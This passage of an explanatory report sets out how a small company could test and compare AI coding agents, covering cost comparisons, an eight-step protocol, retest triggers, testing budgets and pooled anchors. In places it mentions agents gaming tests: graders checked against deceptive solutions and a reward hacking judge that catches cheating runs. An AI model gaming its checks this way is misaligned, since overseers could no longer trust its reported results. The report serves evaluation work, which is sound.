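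|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | $21, 40 minutes | $14, 47 minutes |
| Minecraft-like game | $19, 50 minutes | $14, 48 minutes |
| Flying simulator | $24, 90 minutes | $11, 46 minutes |
| Total | $64, 180 minutes | $39, 141 minutes |

The newer model cost 39% less on the same three games. Each model had only one attempt per game, so the difference could partly be luck, and total cost doesn't measure which games are more fun.

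But test conditions can vary even when the tasks stay the same. Rašić ran Claude Fable 5 from a phone in June, let Claude Sonnet 5 fix a bug in July and used a website's chatbot for some Chinese models. The finished games' source code is also public, so future models may train on it. The tasks will stop distinguishing models once every model can build a good version of each game. The collection is best for showing how performance on a few familiar jobs has changed over a year. Artificial Analysis's index is much better for comparing agents that are on sale in the same month.

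### A protocol for a small reviewer

Suppose a small software company uses one coding agent and is deciding whether to switch to a new one. It has no testing staff and a budget of a few thousand dollars. The eight steps below would give it a result it can still use after the next release.

**1. The test should be designed around the decision it will inform.** That decision determines which tasks and which score to use. Replit, whose customers build software by making requests to an agent, designed a benchmark to choose the models for its own platform. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes how agents build 17 web products through 241 successive requests. A build passes only if the finished product passes every test plan. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. A product has 32 plans on average, so even a 2%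 failure rate leaves many products with at least one fault. A reviewer who didn't have Replit's customers in mind might have reported the 98% instead of the 65%.

**2. Record the full set-up and save everything the agents produce.** The record should cover the model, the harness version, the effort setting and the other items that a result must name. The reviewer can then regrade the saved work later, as Artificial Analysis did, and use saved token counts to recalculate costs after a price change. The reviewer should also find set-up problems before the main test. METR first tries each model on a small separate set of tasks, where it picks a harness and fixes false failures. If it made those adjustments on the main tasks, it could tune the harness to them.

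**3. Some tasks should stay private.** The company's own recently fixed bugs are a good source, because they resemble the work the agent will do and no model has trained on the fixes. Each task needs to be checked before use. ExpertCrowd-SWE confirmed that the reference solution got full marks and that untouched code got none. For nearly half of the tasks, it also confirmed that the grader correctly handled unusual, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions. It published 24 of its 100 tasks so that outsiders could inspect the method, and kept the rest private.

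**4. Rerunning an old agent provides an anchor.** The obvious anchor for this company is the agent it already uses. It should run in the same week and on the same machine as the new agent, with its harness fixed at a known version. If its score on old tasks has moved by more than chance would explain, something other than the new agent has changed. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, so an open-weight model is a safer long-term anchor. Artificial Analysis runs one such model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on its own servers for its harness comparisons.

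Anchors also work when people are part of the test. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had an AI model, METR avoided the problem that spoiled its earlier trial, in which developers didn't want to work without one.

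**5. Graders should not see the agents' names.** A grader who expects Claude to write better code may score its work higher. Graders should see only the finished work, since an agent is easy to recognise from its trajectory, the record of its steps. If an AI model does the grading, the reviewer should compare its grades with a person's on a sample that includes enough bad solutions. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders agree on 90 of 100 items. Each passes 90% of the items, so they would agree on 82% by chance alone. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is then only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If a random sample contains only two faulty solutions, missing one lowers the grader's measured detection rate from 100% to 50%.

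**6. The reviewer should fix the analysis beforehand.** This means writing down the main score, how refusals and timeouts will be handled, and how big a lead would justify switching. Otherwise the reviewer can easily find a measure on which the preferred agent wins. With ten unrelated measures and two equally good agents, there is a 40% chance that at least one measure shows a "significant" difference. Even with a single measure, the result can depend on how the data are analyzed. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative analyses of the same data doubled some recent models' horizons at the 80% success level.

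**7. Reading the trajectories.** The company should first read the trajectories for tasks that one agent solved and the other failed, because those tasks determine the result. It should also read a random sample of the rest. Artificial Analysis's reward hacking judge checks only passing attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which makes sense for catching cheats. When tasks are new and untested, a reviewer also needs to read failures, since a faulty test may have rejected good work. METR uses both software and people to flag suspicious runs, then has several people check the flagged runs.

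**8. Dating results and setting triggers for retesting** Readers can use the date to work out which versions the result applies to. The company can choose triggers in advance so that it neither retests after every minor update nor puts off retesting indefinitely.

### When to test again

The right triggers depend on how much the company has at stake, but these would be a sensible start.

| What happens | What to do |
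|---|---|
| A developer releases a serious new candidate | Run the new agent and the current one on the full set |
| The harness changes its default effort, instructions or tools | Run the current agent on a short alarm test |
| The current agent fails the alarm test | Run it on the full set and compare with its saved results |
| Prices change | Recalculate costs from the saved token counts |
| The best agent solves more than about 90% of the tasks | Replace some of the easy tasks and keep the rest as anchors |
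| The company starts a different kind of work | Write new tasks for it |
| Six months pass without any of these | Run the full set anyway |

Tasks that have become too easy to rank agents are well suited to the alarm test. Suppose the company keeps ten tasks that its agent solves 95% of the time, runs them once a week, and investigates if the agent fails three or more. An agent that still solves 95% of the tasks would set off the alarm in about 1% of weeks. If an update reduced the success rate to 70%, the alarm would have a 62% chance of going off within one week and an 85% chance within two. It would probably miss a decline of only a few points.

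If the company replaces only a few tasks at a time, the tasks shared by the old and new sets give it a second kind of anchor. It can also check for leaks by comparing results on old and new tasks. If a new agent beats the current one by 20 points on tasks that have been in use for a year but by only 2 points on fresh ones, the new agent may have been trained on the old tasks.

A company shouldn't rule out an agent permanently because it failed once. Catasta found that one model family's success rate on ViBench's public products rose from 3% to 53% over three releases, while the cost of a build fell by more than half.

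### What the testing costs

The tests that still separate the leading agents tend to take the longest. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark with 34 tasks, such as rewriting git in another programming language. Each model attempts every task five times, with up to 20 hours per attempt. That is up to 3,400 agent-hours per model (34 × 5 × 20), or 142 days on one machine running one agent at a time, and adding an anchor would double that time.

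SWE-bench Verified is far cheaper to run. In the archived SWE-bench results from Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 took under ten minutes and cost $1.29 per task, so all 500 tasks would take about 80 agent-hours and cost $645. But the top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so four tasks separated first place from third.

Even one task can be expensive. The Decoder reports that METR let AI models spend up to $10,000 trying to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already improved many times.

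The company in the protocol would pay much less. Two agents making three attempts at each of 40 tasks would make 240 attempts, which would cost $1,200 at an assumed $5 each. Staff time could cost more, because grading every attempt by hand would take 40 hours at ten minutes each. Using automatic tests for every attempt and hand-grading only one per task for each agent would reduce that to about 13 hours. By the formula for sample sizes, the company could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more with 40 tasks, but a smaller lead might not justify switching.

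A tester who needs to save money should first drop agents and effort settings that nobody is considering. After that, cutting attempts is better than cutting tasks. FrontierSWE could cut its running time to 1,360 hours by making two attempts at all 34 tasks, or to 1,400 hours by making five attempts at 14 tasks. The totals are similar, but 34 tasks represent the work better than 14. Reducing the time limit from 20 hours to five would save more than either, but the benchmark would no longer measure how agents handle very long jobs.

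If the tester has to drop tasks, the choice of which to drop can decide which model comes first. Snorkel AI (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced what it calls a "tasteful" solution to 33 tasks. All three did so on only 13 tasks, and at least one did so on 55. Someone who kept a third of the tasks could therefore have put any of the three models first. Random selection is safer than picking tasks that seem interesting, because the tester may already know which agent does well on them.

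The anchor should be one of the last things the company cuts. Dropping it would halve the cost of testing, but the company would then have to compare the new agent with results from an earlier month, when the harness, the servers and perhaps the tasks were different.

### Sharing the work

Testers already share some of this work. For its coding index, Artificial Analysis runs other organisations' benchmarks instead of writing its own. It has also published its version of the SWE-Atlas questions and the settings of the AI judge. Princeton HAL lets anyone download the runs behind its leaderboard, so a researcher with a new question about those agents may not have to pay for new runs. METR has released data from both its old and new task sets.

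Small reviewers could pool their results by agreeing on a common anchor. Suppose ten of them each have 40 private tasks, and all use the same open-weight model in the same version of a harness as the anchor. Each could publish how far a new agent scored above the anchor without revealing any tasks. Together they would have 400 tasks, about enough to measure a gap to within 3 points.

This would work only if the reviewers also used the same settings for the new agent and published every result, including the unremarkable ones. Their average would still hide differences between kinds of work. If the new agent led by 15 points on websites and trailed by 5 on data analysis, a data analyst should ignore the average and look for the reviewers whose tasks most resemble their own.
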